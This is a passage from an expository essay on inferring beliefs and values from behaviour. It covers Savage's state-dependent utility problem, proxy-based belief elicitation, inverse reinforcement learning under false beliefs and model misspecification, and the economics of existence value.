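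Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, makes the husband, Mr Smith, a surgeon, so that his wife has good reason to want his opinion before agreeing to the operation. Suppose he thinks success and failure are equally likely. If her death would halve his enjoyment of money, he will bet as if success were twice as likely as failure. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he will pay nothing for a bet on failure, and anyone using Savage's method will conclude that he thinks failure is impossible. Similarly, a political expert who dreads a candidate's victory might refuse to bet on it, no matter how sure she was that it would happen.

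In both versions, Mr Smith's choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so an observer would see nothing wrong. Other changes in his tastes would make his choices inconsistent. Suppose he would become more cautious about money if she died, so that his utility would then be the square root of the sum he received. In Baccelli's example, he can bet on the operation failing, which he thinks 50% likely, or on an event he thinks 10% likely, which can happen only if the operation succeeds. He bets on failure when the prize is $9 but on the unlikely event when it is $100. An observer would notice the inconsistency but could not use Savage's method to find out what he believed.

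Savage replied that Aumann had described the prizes incompletely. Mr Smith wins either "$50 and my wife is alive" or "$50 and my wife is dead", and the utility of such a complete outcome need not vary with the state. But Savage's theory requires people to compare bets that combine any outcome with any state. One such bet would pay "$50 and my wife is alive" if the operation killed her, which nobody could offer. Baccelli adds that Savage's reply rules out state-dependent utility by definition. Savage admitted that the problem was serious, but Tsakas quotes him as saying he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

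Assuming that money is worth the same in every state is arbitrary, even when there is no evidence against it. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed this in 1990 with an example about currencies, which Baccelli (2019) retells in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*. Suppose a trader is indifferent between receiving $100 if a central bank raises interest rates and receiving $100 if it does not. A dollar will be worth one euro if the bank raises rates and half a euro if it does not, so a prize of €100 is worth $100 in the first case and $200 in the second. If we assume that dollars have a constant worth, the trader's bets suggest a 50% probability of a rise, but if we assume that euros do, they suggest 33%. The two currencies cannot both have a constant worth, and the bets do not show which of them does, if either.

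One could still choose a probability by convention. Karni and Schmeidler proposed in 1991 to define utility so that the first extra dollar is worth the same in every state. This preserves the standard finance result that a risk-averse person will buy a little of a risky asset if its expected return is higher than a safe asset's. They say that the resulting probability need not be what the person believes. In the insurance example, it would be 10% for both women, which would mislead the adviser.

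### Three kinds of extra evidence

Since ordinary bets cannot separate beliefs from values, economists have looked for other kinds of evidence. One is a *hypothetical preference*, which is a preference between situations with stipulated probabilities. In *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, Karni and Schmeidler (1980) ask people to compare lotteries whose outcomes specify both the prize and the state. Each woman might compare two lotteries that both give her husband a 50% chance of recovery. One pays her $10,000 if he recovers, and the other pays her some sum if he does not. The first woman would be indifferent if that sum were $10,000, and the second if it were $30,000. Their own beliefs about their husbands' chances don't affect their answers, because the question states the probabilities. The second woman's answer implies that a dollar is worth three times as much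 to her if her husband recovers. We could divide this factor of three out of her insurance choice and find that she gives paralysis a probability of 25%.

Her answers are useful only if she reasons with the stipulated 50%. If every question used the same probabilities, the rescaling argument would apply again, and we could not tell from her answers whether she had. A 1983 version by Karni, Schmeidler and Karl Vind had this limitation, and Baccelli reports that it does not fix beliefs uniquely. To avoid it, the 1980 method also uses comparisons between lotteries with different probabilities, and even between certain outcomes. A football fan might have to compare watching a match in the stadium in the rain with watching it at home while the sun shines. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane also let people compare lotteries in different states.

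Karni and Schmeidler acknowledge that nobody can choose between rain and sunshine, but they think people can make such comparisons. They also assume that a person's preferences within each state are the same in the hypothetical questions as in real bets. If these assumptions hold, the method works for both the cautious Mr Smith and the one who would enjoy money half as much. It can also show whether a man who won't bet on his wife's death thinks it impossible or wouldn't care about the winnings. If he wouldn't care about the winnings, the probability he gives to her death remains unknown.

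People's actions can reveal how they compare outcomes in different states when they have some influence over which state occurs. Jacques Drèze developed this approach from 1961, and one of his examples is an archer. Suppose we offer the archer money to miss the target, and raise the offer until he begins to miss on purpose. At that point, hitting the target for nothing and missing it for money are equally good to him. We learn this without asking him to imagine anything.

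Baccelli's 2019 paper explains why the rescaling argument can fail when a person can influence the state. The archer's chance of hitting the target changes with the bet, because he aims for whatever suits him best. Rescaling would then generally require a different correction for each bet, which a single utility function cannot provide. If the person can produce at least as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states, no rescaled account will fit. The proof assumes that influencing the state takes no effort, or the same effort whatever the person does, and that a prize's value does not depend on which bet the person accepted. It also requires that the person can influence the state, which neither Mr Smith nor the wife can do. Nobody can influence a fact that is already settled, such as whether an engraver put a name on a plaque.

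A third approach, from Jay Lu's *Bayesian Identification* (2019), uses *choices made under varied information*. Tsakas compares it with the proxy method. For example, a doctor might choose treatments for many patients after looking at their scans. Bad scans occur in 60% of patients who will stay paralysed and 20% of those who will recover. If the doctor's choices show that 30% of scans look bad, we can solve 0.6*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*) = 0.3 to find *q*, the share of patients the doctor believes will stay paralysed, which is 25%. If only 24% of scans looked bad, *q* would be 10%.

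This method works for repeated decisions such as hiring and lending, but not for a single event such as one husband's recovery. It also assumes that the doctor expects bad scans as often as they actually occur. If the doctor was too optimistic about patients in general, the method would still attribute the correct belief to the doctor, and would attribute the effect of the optimism to the doctor's values. That is a serious drawback when the aim is to find out whether someone's beliefs are mistaken.

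### The proxy method

Tsakas uses ordinary bets, but adds bets on a second unknown fact, called a *proxy*. The proxy must be related to the state, and the person must not care about it once she knows the state. In the main example, the husband takes part in a trial of a new drug. The wife knows that he has a 50% chance of receiving the drug and a 50% chance of receiving a placebo, but not which he gets. The method has four steps:

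1. Offer her bets on whether he received the drug that count only if he recovers. All the payments then come in the same state, so the worth of money in that state cannot distort her answer. Suppose she thinks that, if he recovers, there is an 80% chance that he had the drug.
2. Do the same for the case in which he stays paralysed. Suppose her answer is 40%.
3. Combine these answers with the known 50%. If *r* is the probability she gives to recovery during the trial, then 0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5, so *r* is 25%.
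4. Remove the effect of the drug. She gives a probability of 0.25 × 0.2 = 5% to his receiving the placebo and recovering. The placebo itself has a probability of 50%, so she gives recovery a 10% chance if he receives it. The placebo does nothing, so this was also her belief before the trial.

If she was also indifferent to the insurance policy, we can now work out how she values money. She gives paralysis a probability of 90%, so the equation 90*q* = 10*k*(1 − *q*) implies that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers as if he is paralysed. If we had assumed that money was worth the same in both states, we would have concluded that she gave recovery a 90% chance rather than 10%. The numbers are invented, and a ratio of 81 is hard to believe, but they show how large the error could be.

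The rescaling fails because she knows that her chance of receiving the drug was 50%. If she had really given recovery a 50% chance during the trial, then, given her answers in the first two steps, she would have to believe that the chance of receiving the drug was 60% (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4).

For the method to work, she must not care whether he took the drug once she knows whether he has recovered. She might care if the drug had unpleasant side effects. She must also believe that the placebo makes no difference, accept the figure of 50%, and think that the drug affects his chances. If she thought the drug had no effect, both of her answers would be 50%, and any value of *r* would fit. Her bets can test only whether she thinks the drug has an effect, and even that test assumes that she does not care about the drug for its own sake.

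Tsakas compares choosing a proxy to using *instrumental variables* in statistics, where researchers replace an implausible assumption about the variable of interest with a more plausible one about another variable. If one proxy seems doubtful, researchers can look for another, such as a gene that half of all men carry and that affects only recovery.

Researchers can also make a proxy. Tsakas suggests asking a group of experts whether the husband will recover, then putting a green ball in an urn for each yes and a red ball for each no. The researchers add meaningless balls, half green and half red, and draw one ball at random. If it is green, they tell the wife its colour and what share of the green balls came from experts. The proxy is whether the drawn ball came from an expert. The wife need not think the experts are reliable, as long as she thinks their predictions carry some information.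 Tsakas proposes a similar test for voters who overrate their own candidate's chances. It is meant to show how much of this is wishful thinking and how much is a measurement error that arises because money is worth more to them if their side wins.

The proxy method requires the person to reason carefully backwards from an outcome to its possible cause. Small errors can also change the result a good deal. If the wife had answered 70% instead of 80% in the first step, the method would have put her belief in recovery at 20% instead of 10%. The method also fails for a husband to whom money would mean nothing after his wife's death, because he would not care about any bet that paid only if she died.

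### Are choices ever enough?

In 2015 Baccelli argued that if a person has no influence over the state, any complete solution must use preferences that go beyond choices. Rival accounts of Mr Smith predict all the same choices, so deciding between them requires something else. Hypothetical preferences can be used, but some of them are between his wife's certain survival and her certain death, a choice he could never face.

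The proxy method observes only whether the wife accepts or refuses bets, but it also assumes that once she knows whether her husband has recovered, she doesn't care whether he took the drug. Without that assumption, rescaling is still possible, because a suitable difference in what money is worth to her depending on whether he took the drug could make almost any belief fit her bets. Tsakas accepts that no choice she makes can rule this out. Baccelli was therefore right that choices alone are not enough, at least for someone who maximises expected utility. But the missing ingredient can be an assumption about what she cares about, of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann call normative, rather than a preference between impossible options. Few people would dispute that a wife cares about her husband's recovery and not about which pill he took.

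In 2019, Baccelli qualified the argument for people who do not maximise expected utility. Someone very averse to uncertainty might consider a range of probabilities and judge each bet by the least favourable one. The probability they use then changes from bet to bet, as it did for the archer, even though they cannot influence the state. If the range is varied enough, an observer can recover all of these probabilities from the bets, provided that the worth of a prize does not also depend on the bet. Oddly, people who maximise expected utility reveal less about their beliefs than people who do not. Even so, the recovered range may reflect a dislike of uncertainty as well as belief.

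The same limit appears in recent work on values that depend on what would have happened otherwise. A doctor may regret an operation more if the patient would have recovered without it, but nobody can observe that once the operation is done. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) proves that if people compare options only within each state, their preferences identify neither the probabilities nor the utilities. Comparisons across states identify more, but the doctor's choices can't reveal them because the doctor cannot choose whether the patient would have recovered anyway.

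## Can algorithms infer beliefs and values together?

A woman leaves her office to get a coffee. She skips the café round the corner and walks ten minutes to another. She may prefer the far café, or she may prefer the near one and wrongly believe it is closed. To weigh these explanations, an algorithm given only a record of her walk needs a starting probability for each.

Suppose it gives even odds to her preferring either café, and a probability *q* to her thinking that the near one is closed, whichever she prefers. If she prefers the far café, she will go there in any case. If she prefers the near one, she will go to the far one only if she has the false belief. Once she has gone to the far café, the probability that she really prefers it is

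0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*) = 1 / (1 + *q*).

The answer is 83% if *q* was 20%, and 67% if *q* was 50%. She took the same walk in both cases, so the whole difference comes from what the algorithm assumed about her beliefs.

Watching her take the same walk again does not help while her belief stays the same. Both explanations predict every repeat with certainty, so their probabilities do not change. Repetition would help if she formed her belief afresh each morning. With an independent 20% chance of a mistake each day, two walks would raise the probability of a real preference to 96%, because two mistakes in a row are unlikely. But false beliefs tend to last, and someone who thinks a café has closed has little reason to go and check.

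### Calculating beliefs and inferring them

The easiest way to include beliefs in IRL is to calculate them. Jaedeug Choi and Kee-Eung Kim did this in 2011, when they extended IRL to people who see only part of the state. Their learner is given a model of how the world works and what the person has observed, and it calculates what the person should believe. Suppose cafés like the near one are closed 20% of the time, and a friend who is right 80% of the time tells the woman it is closed. She should then believe there is a 50% chance that it is closed. If she still goes to the far café, the learner can infer that the far one is worth at least half as much to her as the near one.

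This learner can represent people as uncertain but not as mistaken. If the woman trusts her friend completely, her choice shows only that she would rather have the far café's coffee than none, so the learner infers more than her choice supports.

Psychologists had meanwhile developed models that allow for mistakes. *Bayesian theory of mind* treats people as planning sensibly from beliefs that may be false, and uses probability to infer their beliefs and desires together from their actions. In the best-known experiments, published by Chris Baker and colleagues in 2017, participants watched animations of a hungry student on a campus where three food trucks, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, use two parking places. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near place, but a building hides the far place. The student walks past the Korean truck, looks round the building,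 finds the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

Most people conclude that the student wanted Mexican food, although no Mexican truck appears in the scene. Going past the Korean truck shows that the student hoped for something better, and turning back shows that the student didn't want Lebanese food more. The student must also have thought there was a fair chance that the Mexican truck was behind the building. The model's ratings of the student's beliefs and desires were close to the participants'. This shows that the model's reasoning resembles people's, but not that either is right about real students. The experimenters also fixed in advance which trucks existed, what the student could see, and how well the student planned.

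The student's behaviour is more informative than the coffee drinker's because the student looked, was surprised and reacted. If the coffee drinker had reached the far café, seen a notice saying that the near one was open, and turned round, one walk would have been enough to infer both what she believed and what she wanted.

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2016), Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman modelled agents who can give in to temptation as well as lack information. Their simulated diners may not know that a restaurant is closed. They may also be *hyperbolic discounters*, who give so much weight to immediate rewards that they abandon their own plans. One diner sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and gives in. A learner that assumes consistent planning would struggle to explain this, because a diner who wanted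 doughnuts all along could have gone to another shop closer to home. A learner that allows for temptation can infer that the diner would rather have eaten at the café. The simulated worlds were small and hand-built, and the researchers specified which weaknesses the learner could consider.

### What has to be known in advance

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) is the most recent survey of the field. It covers both IRL and dynamic discrete choice, an older counterpart from economics that uses nearly the same mathematics, and explains what researchers can identify from behaviour when the unknowns include a person's beliefs as well as her rewards and discount factor.

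A person's choices provide too little information to determine even her rewards, and the shortfall is far larger when her beliefs are also unknown. With ten states and three actions, her choice probabilities provide 20 independent numbers, but there are 30 unknown rewards and an unknown discount factor. Her beliefs about where each action leads add 270 unknowns, because each of the 30 combinations of state and action has ten next-state probabilities, nine of which can vary independently. Rawat and Rust conclude that nobody can recover both beliefs and rewards uniquely without strong assumptions about them.

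Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's expectations match the actual probabilities. A researcher with enough data can then estimate those probabilities from what happened and treat them as the person's beliefs. Given a known discount factor and an anchor action in each state, the researcher can also determine the rewards, as when nothing is hidden. The assumption makes the problem soluble by ruling out false beliefs. For the coffee drinker, it would set *q* to zero, and the researcher would conclude that she certainly prefers the far café.

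Newer methods can make the same assumption without stating it. *Model-free* IRL learns rewards directly from records of what people did and what happened next, without estimating the probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that this works only if people expected the kind of thing that happened. One of their examples is a 2026 study by Lee, Sudhir and Wang of serial fiction readers, who decide after each chapter whether to continue. The decision depends on what a reader expects from the next chapter, which no dataset records. The study instead used the text of the chapters that followed, and set the reward for giving up at zero as the anchor. If cliffhangers regularly made readers expect more than they got, the method would wrongly attribute their decisions to continue to enjoyment of the chapters that followed.

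### Learning beliefs where the goal is known

When researchers know what someone wants, they can infer the person's beliefs from their behaviour. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis players in which Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong assumed that a server wants to win the game, with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and limited the form that the server's beliefs could take. They then used the directions of the players' serves to infer how likely the players thought each direction was to win. The players did not serve as well as they could have, and the researchers attribute this to distorted beliefs.

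Tennis is an unusually favourable case because the rules define the goal. Even so, a player who was saving energy for the next set, or who hated to double-fault in public, would appear in the results to have odd beliefs about serving.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) presents a method for inferring the rewards of people who misunderstand the *dynamics* of a situation, meaning how actions change the state. The method first uses a person's actions in tasks with known rewards to find beliefs about the dynamics under which those actions would have been nearly optimal. It then holds those beliefs fixed and infers the person's rewards in new tasks.

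The first stage requires more than one task. If the learner knows only that a person wants to reach a certain square, it can explain anything the person does by assuming they believe every action leads straight there. Several tasks with different goals rule this out, because one set of beliefs has to explain the person's actions in all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried limiting the learner to beliefs in which the person confuses one control with another but does not expect impossible moves. This helped when the person's beliefs were not far from the truth.

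One experiment compared three ways of inferring rewards from the behaviour of simulated people in a small grid. Standard IRL, which assumed that these people understood the grid, failed to learn what they wanted, while the two-stage method recovered accurate rewards. A third method, which tried to learn the rewards and the false beliefs at the same time, did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

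Reddy and colleagues also had 12 people play a game in which they had to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most of them crashed often. Their play was best explained by a belief that the game ran more slowly than it did. The researchers then built an assistant that calculated where each key press would have taken the spacecraft in that slower game, and chose the action that would take it there in the real one. With its help, players landed more often and crashed less often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

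The assistant was clearly useful, but its success does not prove that the players believed the game was slow. People who understood the game's speed perfectly but reacted slowly might have played in much the same way. Reddy and colleagues similarly accept that people may know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the real dynamics are too hard to think through. The study also did not test whether the method could discover what human players wanted, because the researchers already knew that.

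An algorithm can use known goals without modelling beliefs at all. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it, so that it learned to predict the rewards directly from the behaviour. They proved that with enough examples the method does as well as the behaviour allows, however irrational the people are. It also came close to the best possible score on Shah and colleagues' test of biased simulated agents.

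The guarantee holds only if the people the system is later used on behave like the people in the examples. Suppose such a network were trained on coffee drinkers, half of whom prefer each café and a fifth of whom wrongly think the near one is closed. It would learn to give an 83% chance that someone walking to the far café prefers it, which is the best possible estimate. In a town where half the people had the false belief, the right answer would be 67%, but the network would still give 83%.

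### Estimating both at once

Often nobody knows the person's goals or beliefs, and researchers can only say that some combinations are more plausible than others. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the rewards and beliefs that maximise the average of

log P(action taken) + λ log P(what happened next).

The first term measures how well the rewards and beliefs together explain what the person did. The second measures how well those beliefs would have predicted the actual results. Researchers set λ according to how accurate they think the person's beliefs are. When λ is zero, the method allows the person to believe anything, and a very large λ brings back the assumption of rational expectations.

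A man who spends every weekend looking for gold in a river may value gold very highly, or he may value it moderately and overrate his chances of finding it. We cannot tell which from his trips alone, because either would make a trip equally attractive to him. The second term counts against the optimistic explanation, since it implies that he expected finds that never came. The larger λ is, the more of his behaviour the method will attribute to how much he values gold.

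Wei and colleagues say that this reduces the ambiguity only "to some extent". The researchers choose λ, much as they chose *q* for the coffee drinker, and cannot infer it from the man's behaviour. Their experiments measured how well simulated robots performed after learning from an expert. The method did better than competing methods, particularly when it assumed that the expert had accurate beliefs. These results make it valuable for robotics, but they provide little evidence of whether it would recognise a man with false hopes.

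### One goal, two sets of beliefs

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) separate goals from beliefs by asking people to compare short clips of behaviour, as RLHF often does. In their example, a robot on a grid is looking for treasure, and each step has a small cost. In one clip it takes a single step to the left edge, and in the other it takes two steps towards the treasure. Most people would prefer the second clip, but someone who thought the robot could leave the grid on the left and reappear on the right, beside the treasure, would prefer the first.

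A common model of such choices adds up the rewards within each clip. It implies that everyone should prefer the first clip, because the penalty for one step is smaller than for two. This leaves out beliefs about what comes next. A later model scores each step by comparing it with the best available step, but assumes that the person knows which step is best. If a learner using this model is given the information that the left edge is a dead end, it will infer that a person who prefers the first clip wants the robot to be at the left edge.

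Marklund and Van Roy instead use the *bootstrapped return*, which is the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the person's own estimate of what will follow:

r(*s*₀, *a*₀) + … + r(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ₋₁) + V(*s*ₜ),

where *s*ₜ is the state in which the clip ends. The estimate V may be completely wrong. The learner has to find both r and V from the person's choices, and it uses only r to decide what the robot should pursue.

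Suppose, for example, that each step gives a reward of −1 and β is 1. Two people both value the end of the second clip at 7. The one who thinks the grid wraps around values the left edge at 9, and the other values it at 4.

| | First clip (one step, to the left edge) | Second clip (two steps, towards the treasure) |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks the grid wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 7 = 5 |
| Thinks the edge is a dead end | −1 + 4 = 3 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

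Suppose the two people then compare two clips that both end at the left edge, one after a single step and the other after three. The value of the edge cancels out, so both people choose the shorter clip 88% of the time. From this rate, the learner can infer that two extra steps lower a clip's value by 2. It can then use the penalty per step to calculate, from the first pair of clips, how much each person values the left edge relative to the end of the second clip.

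Marklund and Van Roy prove a general version of this under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences between whole futures, including gambles between them. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines following it. Her picture of that future may be false, but it must be the same picture for every clip, and where the robot starts must make no difference in the long run. Some r and V will then match her choices, and any r that belongs to a matching pair will rank whole futures as she does. (The rescaling that defeats ordinary bets does not arise here, because the clips show what happens instead of leaving the person to guess.)

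They tested the method on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One knew that the walls were solid. The other thought that the robot could pass through a wall and emerge on the opposite side, and so overvalued the other corners. The learner recovered the same reward function from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons between clips to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Those comparisons deliberately excluded pairs of clips with the same ending. Learning was faster in tests where all the clips ended in the same place.

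The simulated people chose exactly according to the learner's model, and how well real people fit that model is still unknown. The method also handles only one kind of false belief, about what will happen after the clip ends. If a clip shows the robot standing on a painted box that looks like the treasure, a person who mistakes the box for the treasure has a false belief about the clip itself, and the learner will conclude that she wants the painted box. Her belief that the robot has succeeded would affect r, and the method cannot separate that effect from the effect of her goal.

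### Good predictions from a wrong model

All these methods assume that people reason in some particular way, and real people are unlikely to fit any of the assumptions exactly. A model that predicts a person's actions well may therefore still be wrong about her values. Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains why. If a model can match the process that produced the data, then under some technical conditions fitting it to enough data will also recover the correct latent variables, but there is no such guarantee if the model is misspecified.

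Steinhardt illustrates this by fitting a straight line to data that follow a curve. If the true relationship is *y* = *x*² and all the data lie between *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, the best line has a slope of 1 and fits quite well. If the data lie between *x* = 4 and *x* = 5, the best line has a slope of 9. Neither is the true slope, because a curve has no single slope. More data from the same range would not help. The first line would still be badly wrong elsewhere, giving a value just under 5 at *x* = 5, where the true value is 25.

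A further difficulty is that people may have true values and beliefs that the model fails to recover. Steinhardt imagines a model that infers how much people like various drinks from what they buy. People want cold drinks on hot days, but the data do not include the temperature. If a shop put up new posters in hot weather, the model might attribute the change in sales to the posters. It might also underestimate the strength of people's tastes and treat their changing choices as random. In either case, the model could predict sales well even though the variable labelled "utility function" misrepresented what customers want.

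Steinhardt and Evans apply the argument to inverse reinforcement learning. Their examples include a person who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes people have full knowledge will infer that the person wanted a walk. If someone takes a medicine that is widely known not to work, they may believe in it, may have picked up the wrong packet, or may want its side effects. Someone who keeps forgetting and resetting a password might seem to enjoy resetting passwords.

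In another example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and does it on the last day she can. Steinhardt and Evans ran two models on her behaviour. The first assumed that she planned optimally apart from random mistakes. After she had waited six days, it gave a very high probability that finishing mattered less to her than avoiding the work. When she finally did the work, the estimate returned roughly to its starting point, because the model could fit the whole sequence only if she often acted at random. The second model also allowed for hyperbolic discounting, and it never gave a high probability that Alice did not care about finishing.

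A false account of someone's values can go undetected because it predicts their actions correctly almost every time. Suppose a person does boring work for 99 days to achieve something important on the hundredth. An algorithm that infers that the person enjoys boring work will predict correctly on 99 days out of 100. An algorithm that identifies the goal but makes small errors about the plan might be right on only 98, and so look worse. Much of the available data would make the mistake harder to detect, because websites record short stretches of many people's lives more often than the whole of anyone's plan.

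Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that a good enough model could tell apart a person working towards a goal and someone who enjoys the work, since the two do the work differently. But they point to a warning from the history of language modelling. Linguists have good grounds for thinking that sentences are structured like trees, yet for a long time models that treated a sentence as a simple chain of words predicted the next word better than tree-based models did.

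Steinhardt proposes judging a model by its predictions across many different situations, including ones created by intervening. A model that credits the posters would fail if the shop put them up in January. Economists have run such tests. Rawat and Rust cite two studies in which researchers fitted a model to an experiment's control group and then accurately predicted how the treatment group would behave. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, but it cannot distinguish between two accounts of a person that predict the same behaviour in every situation, such as a competent planner and a perverse one with reversed values.

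Narrow models of people are likely to be wrong, but widening them brings back the ambiguity that the narrow assumptions had removed. A reader of Steinhardt's essay objected that a capable AI system would not keep fitting a straight line to plainly curved data, but would try other models until one fitted. This is a fair answer for the curve, where the mistake shows up in the data. But a learner that may try any account of a person's beliefs, biases and values runs into the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

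### How much error can a model tolerate?

Every model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) consider a learner with unlimited data but a wrong model of how the person chooses. They ask whether the learner would still infer a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, and whether that function would rank all policies correctly.

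| What the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None, and the ranking can be wrong even if the assumption is true |
| The person is Boltzmann-rational | Any, so long as the best actions are the most frequent ones in every state | A wrong value of β |
| The person maximises reward plus a bonus for variety | Some, but they are hard to describe | A wrong weight on the bonus |

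The middle row does not require people to follow the Boltzmann formula. Their mistakes can take almost any pattern, provided that in each situation they do the best thing more often than anything else. But false beliefs break this condition. Someone who wrongly thinks the near café is closed will go to the wrong café on most days.

Suppose the near café is worth 5 to her, the far one is worth 3 after accounting for the longer walk, and a closed café is worth nothing. If she is 90% sure that the near one is closed, its expected value to her is 0.5. With β = 1, she will go to the far café 92% of the time. A learner that assumes she knows the near one is open will infer that she values the far café 2.5 more than the near one, when she actually values it 2 less. More data will make the learner more confident in this wrong estimate.

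Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner is wrong about the transition probabilities the person acts on, none of the standard models guarantees that the inferred reward will have even the same best policies as her true reward. The same is true if the learner is wrong about her discount factor, except where actions make no difference to what happens. The result holds for any model in which rewards that rank policies the same way produce the same behaviour, which includes most natural models.

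The result about discounting surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily. For example, a woman can take a training course whose dullness is worth −3 to her this month and whose benefit is worth 4 next month. Her discount factor is 0.5, so the course is worth −1 to her overall, and with β = 1 she takes it 27% of the time. A learner that is given the −3 but uses a discount factor of 0.9 will fit her behaviour perfectly by estimating the benefit at about 2.2. If the course later becomes available with the same dullness but an immediate benefit, the learner will advise her against it, although she would gain 1.

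These theorems require the learned reward function to have exactly the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate expect that nearly correct discounting and dynamics would usually give nearly correct results, but their 2023 paper does not measure how large the errors could be. Doing so requires a distance between reward functions that reflects the decisions they lead to. Numerical difference is a poor choice because multiplying every reward by a thousand makes it enormous without changing any decisions. It can also be tiny when every decision is reversed, which happens if very small rewards change sign. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use distances designed to avoid this problem and find that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards.

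Prior information about a person's values can make a learner less sensitive to errors in its model of her behaviour. If she wants only one thing, and only one step can achieve it, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best, so a mistake about it does no harm. Skalse and Abate suggest more generally that when a person's values probably belong to a limited class, and the learner searches only that class, its model needs to be robust only there. Given only that the coffee drinker always prefers the shorter walk, a learner could infer from her trip to the far café that she thought the near one was closed.

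## Can behaviour reveal the value of things it never affects?

We can learn something about a woman's taste in coffee from where she chooses to drink it. She may care just as much whether people in a distant city are happy, but if nothing she does affects them, her choices won't show it. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth uses the example of people one will never meet to show that behaviour does not determine a person's values, even if that person reasons perfectly.

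### Why the value of strangers cancels out

Let *x* stand for everything the woman's actions can change, and *y* for everything they cannot, including the lives of the strangers. Suppose that her utility is a sum of two parts,

U(*x*, *y*) = f(*x*) + g(*y*).

Wentworth's idealised agent could ignore people it had no effect on, because their terms cancelled from its decisions. The same cancellation hides the woman's feelings about the strangers from an observer. E[g(*y*)] is the same for any two actions, *a* and *b*, so the difference in expected utility between them is

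E[U | do(*a*)] − E[U | do(*b*)] = E[f(*x*) | do(*a*)] − E[f(*x*) | do(*b*)],

whatever g is. A woman who wishes the strangers well, one who is indifferent to them and one who hopes they suffer will all make the same choices and, if they are Boltzmann-rational, the same mistakes.

Behaviour can reveal that a person values something only if she thinks she can affect it. A woman who believes that lighting a candle protects sailors will light candles, and an observer who knows about this belief can learn that she cares about sailors, even if the candles do nothing.

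A system that could do only what she can do herself would not need the missing information, because g would cancel from its comparisons too. But a system that could affect the strangers would need to know g. If it assumed g was zero, it would make them all miserable to save her a penny. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, makes the general point that the more outcomes a system can influence, the more of a person's values it has to get right. For example, a program that picks the next song needs to know only the person's taste in music.

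### When the two parts interact

How much the woman values the outcomes of her choices may depend on facts she can't affect. Suppose she has a sister abroad who is recovering from an operation, and she has to decide whether to go to a concert. Her utilities are as follows.

| | Sister is well | Sister is ill |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the concert | 13 | 5 |
| Stays at home | 10 | 4 |

The concert is worth 3 to her if her sister is well and 1 if her sister is ill. With β = 1, she will go 95% of the time after good news and 73% after bad news. How often she goes therefore depends on her sister's health, which she cannot influence.

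If we add 100 to both numbers in the right-hand column, she would still go to the same concerts, but she would much prefer her sister to be ill. In general, an observer cannot tell from her choices whether her utility is U(*x*, *y*) or U(*x*, *y*) + *k*(*y*), where *k* is any function of the things she cannot change. Her choices can show how her sister's health changes the value of a concert, but not how much she values her sister's health itself. Even the first requires the observer to know what she believes, because belief and utility are otherwise confounded, as they are in bets.

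If a woman stops going to concerts while her sister is ill, most people would sensibly guess that she is fond of her sister. This guess relies on knowing what people are like, because she might equally be staying in because she expects to have to answer the telephone.

### Existence value

Economists met this problem when they tried to put a value on wild places. Conservation economics had mostly been about saving timber and minerals for later use. In *Conservation Reconsidered* (1967), John Krutilla argued that this was becoming less urgent because industry kept finding substitutes for scarce materials. But no technology could produce another Grand Canyon, and some people were glad that wilderness existed even though they would never visit it and might hate it if they did. Krutilla thought that losing it would make them poorer in as real a sense as a cut in income. Because the owner of a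 canyon can charge only those who visit, a market valuation of a dam there would include the electricity it produced but leave out much of what it destroyed. Economists call the value people place on wilderness they never visit *existence value* or *passive-use value*.

In 1974, the Swedish economist Karl-Göran Mäler identified a condition under which market behaviour is enough. Suppose an angler's trips to a lake are worth $300 a year more to her than they cost when the lake is clean, and $100 more when it is polluted. Economists can estimate such figures from how often people visit the lake, and how far they travel, when it is clean and when it is polluted. Mäler's condition, *weak complementarity*, is that if she made no trips, she would not care whether the lake was clean. It must also be possible for her to do without the trips. In the notation above, with 0 standing for no trips, U(0,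 *y*) is the same for every *y*. This removes the ambiguity, because adding any *k*(*y*) that varied with *y* would break the condition. Cleaning the lake is then worth $300 − $100 = $200 a year to her.

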